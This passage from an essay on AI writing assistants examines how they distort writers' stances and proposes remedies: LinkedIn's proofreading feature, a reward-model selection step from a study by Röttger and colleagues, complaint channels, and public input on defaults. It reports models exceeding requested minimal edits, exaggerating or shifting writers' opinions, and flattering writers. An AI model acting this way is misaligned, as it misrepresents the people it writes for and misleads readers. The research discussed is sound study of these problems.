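Much of the trouble begins with requests such as "make this better", which may mean anything from fixing the spelling to rewriting the whole text. Separate buttons for correcting and rewriting would let the writer choose. The maker would have to enforce the difference, because when Abdulhai and colleagues told models to make minimal edits, the models still changed far more than the students had in their own revisions. A program could reject any "correction" that replaced more than a few words in a sentence. The corrected text would be less polished, and people writing in a second language may often prefer the full rewrite.

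At the end of July 2026, LinkedIn announced that it would replace its "enhance your post" button, which returned a rewritten post, with a feature that proofreads posts without changing the user's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The new feature marks its suggestions in the text, and the writer decides whether to apply them (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*).

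The new design is much closer to advice than the old one under the five-question test, because writers can see and refuse a change before it takes effect. But only paying Premium members get it. LinkedIn also doesn't appear to have backed its promise about voice by publishing any test of whether the suggestions preserve people's opinions. Hutchinson thinks the company is partly rebranding AI editing as proofreading. If so, the suggestions might still go well beyond grammar.

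LinkedIn announced the switch together with measures against "AI slop", its term for low-quality automated posts. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the detection company Pangram had flagged 40% of long posts on the site as fully AI-generated. LinkedIn may have made the switch because the old tool had become an embarrassment or because too few people used it. Nothing in the announcement suggests that biased edits were the reason. The design has the same strengths and weaknesses whatever the motive, and other makers can copy it.

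### Settings for tone and stance

Settings address a different failure, in which a tool writes in the same manner for everyone. A blunt writer could ask the tool to stay blunt, and the tenant could choose "keep my opinion as strong as I wrote it". Getting the model to follow these settings is difficult.

Röttger and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in a study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They focused on the model's tendency to make writers seem more extreme, a large effect that writers disliked. Each writer listed reasons for their opinion on each of three propositions. The model turned one list into a paragraph in the ordinary way, another with an extra instruction, and the third with an extra selection step.

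The 113-word instruction told the model that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. Ordinary AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than their own paragraphs did. With the instruction, the gap was 6.2 points, a reduction that could be due to chance (p = .08).

A "keep my stance" setting that only adds a few sentences to the prompt would therefore probably disappoint people. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested also shifted opinions even when told to preserve the writer's meaning, yet their edits changed readily when the prompt contained an ideological viewpoint. It may be easier to steer a model toward a chosen view than to stop it from changing the writer's, perhaps because the model has no good way to measure how much it has changed.

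The selection step supplied such a measure. Röttger and colleagues trained two reward models, programs that predict how people will rate a text. One predicted where readers would place the author of an AI paragraph, from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favour). The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers would place the author of the writer's own paragraph. The AI wrote ten candidates, and the software compared how far each one was from the midpoint of 50:

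added extremity = |AI paragraph − 50| − |own paragraph − 50|

It multiplied any added extremity by 0.688 and any lost extremity by 0.448, then picked the candidate with the lowest result. The weights reflect how many writers in the main study objected to each kind of change.

Suppose the software predicts that readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 65, which is 15 points from the middle. (These scores are invented.) Candidate A scores 72, which is 7 points more extreme, so its penalty is 0.688 × 7 ≈ 4.8. Candidate B scores 56, which is 9 points less extreme, so its penalty is 0.448 × 9 ≈ 4.0. The software picks B, although A is closer to the writer's position. Even the repair therefore contains a speech norm, a preference for understatement. The formula also ignores which side a text is on. A candidate at 35 would get no penalty, so the method relies on the model not to switch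 sides.

The selection step cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the resulting AI paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% for ordinary AI paragraphs. The step also reduced the gains in apparent confidence and clarity by about 27% each, and the gain in apparent knowledge by about 17%, because readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find that writer confident and clear.

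Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build less distortive tools unless someone resolves this trade-off. That seems right for a single default that has to suit everyone, but it is less clear for an optional setting, because writers still preferred the less distorted paragraphs to their own almost half the time. A developer could offer one version as the most polished and another as the closest to what the writer would have written.

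The setting could still misjudge a particular writer even if it reduced the average distortion, because the two reward models were wrong by about 6 and 9 points on average. It would also have to generate ten drafts for every one the writer sees. The study started from lists of reasons, so the method still needs to be tested on finished drafts, which the tool distorts less to begin with.

A personal setting also ranks below everyone else's instructions, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that Claude's constitution follows this order. An employer's instruction to use a "professional tone" could therefore override an employee's choice. If it does, the product should tell the employee that their setting has no effect.

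### Whether settings would flatter each writer

Some people worry that personal settings would give every writer text that flatters their opinions. A tool that had learned a tenant's opinions could make a complaint to the landlord sound better founded than it is, and the landlord's tool could do the same for the reply.

The current default already flatters writers, though. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, it made them seem better educated, richer and more confident. The setting that kept closer to writers' stances flattered them less, which is probably why they liked it less.

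The worry applies more strongly to settings that amplify a view, such as "always make my case as strongly as possible". Even then, a one-sided letter isn't flattery if the tenant asked for one, because readers know that a complaint argues a case. The tool flatters the tenant only if it also describes the letter as fair and accurate when it isn't. The maker should apply settings to the draft but not to the tool's comments on facts, legal risks and weak arguments. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which ChatGPT is objective by default but adapts to its users.

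Settings could still make public debate harsher if millions of people chose to make their writing more forceful. A sensible default would match the strength of the writer's own text, and a writer who wanted something stronger would have to ask for it each time. Settings that vary between writers might also do less harm to a population than one shared bias, since shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

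### Complaints and appeals

A complaint channel lets writers report errors that the maker's own tests missed. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic's customers can compare an answer with Claude's constitution and send the company feedback if the two don't match. That helps someone who has read the constitution, but the tenant needs a button next to the edit, with a choice such as "this changed what I meant".

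People will use a simple feedback button. Fortune (2026) reported in August that about a million people had clicked LinkedIn's "Seems like AI slop" button less than a month after it appeared. The button is for readers who dislike a post, so writers can't use it to report a bad edit. But the flags could give writers a rough idea of how readers see them, though only after the post is public. Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, said in a statement quoted by Tubefilter (2026) that people who refine their thoughts with AI "want to know when they sound inauthentic". Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues never learned how readers saw them.

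Platforms that remove a post usually let its author appeal, which matters because only the platform can put the post back. But a writer can restore the word "crook" in a second, and the tenant would have posted something or lost interest before a reviewer ruled on the edit. Individual appeals are worth the expense when a company suspends an account or locks a document, as the novelist Mitu said WPS had done, but they add little for an ordinary edit.

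Complaints about edits are more valuable as evidence of a pattern than as individual appeals. In a report to California's attorney general on its content moderation, LinkedIn said that it lets authors appeal decisions and periodically retrains its automated system to reflect reviewers' decisions and trends in user reports. The maker of a writing tool could put most of its effort into using complaints to improve the tool. If 50 people complained that the tool had softened criticism of their local council, staff could try to reproduce the problem with posts about other councils, fix it, and add those posts to the regular tests.

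Retraining the model directly on complaints would be risky, because an organised campaign could file thousands of them to push the tool towards its own side. The company should instead respond to complaints by testing the tool, and use the results to decide whether to change anything. It should then tell the people who complained what it found, because otherwise they can't know whether complaining has any effect.

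The main drawback of complaining is that the writer loses some privacy, since a useful complaint includes the text before and after the edit. The tool could let people submit only the affected sentence, and attach the model version automatically so that staff can repeat the edit.

### Moving to another model

A writer who can't resolve a problem with one tool can switch to another. This works well against refusals, because models differ widely in what they refuse. When one of Anthropic's models refused to write a person's flyer in March 2026, that person could have got it from Grok 4 Fast. Developers can make switching easier by letting people export their saved instructions and settings.

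Changing models does much less to reduce distortion. Röttger and colleagues found average changes of 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT across the 20 attributes that readers rated on a 100-point scale, so switching between these models would have made almost no difference.

Some writers could use an open-weight model, which its developer publishes so that others can run it on their own machines. This removes a company's system prompt and any separate filters. It also protects writers from silent updates, because their copy stays the same until they replace it. But the norms from training remain. Eight of the nine models in which Tsirtsis and colleagues found biased edits were open-weight. A skilled user could retrain a model on their own writing, but most people lack the time and equipment.

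### Asking the public about the defaults

Most people never change a setting, so the defaults matter more than any of these controls. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public what their models' rules should be.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the earlier exercise, which the company ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The votes revealed two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept the rules that both groups supported. The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

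Anthropic then trained two small test models, one on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias against social groups on a standard test, and people found it just as helpful. But the two models hardly differed politically. Both gave answers slightly more representative of liberals than of conservatives, although the public had asked for balanced information that reflected all sides. Anthropic had used the same training prompts for both models and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

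Requiring consensus also excluded the questions on which people disagree most. Participants proposed both that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, but neither proposal was adopted. A method that keeps only what everyone accepts can't settle how a tool should edit a post about abortion.

Anthropic seems to have consulted a narrower group for its 2026 constitution. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude.

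OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which include some of the subjects where a tool's speech norms matter most.

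OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these disagreements suggested, including new wording for its rule on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). LLMBase reports that OpenAI declined or deferred others, on political content tailored to particular people and on erotica. The company explained that its reviewers had to consider risks that individual rankings don't reveal, such as mass manipulation. That is a fair point, since a person comparing four answers isn't thinking about the effect of a campaign sending a million of them. But the company kept the final decision, and it didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood them. The survey was a consultation and fell short of the consent that Suzor thought legitimate governance required.

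Both exercises were about how a chatbot should answer. To get public input on editing, a maker could show people of different political views an original post and the tool's version, and ask whether the author was still making the same argument. Edits that writers have complained about would be a good place to start.
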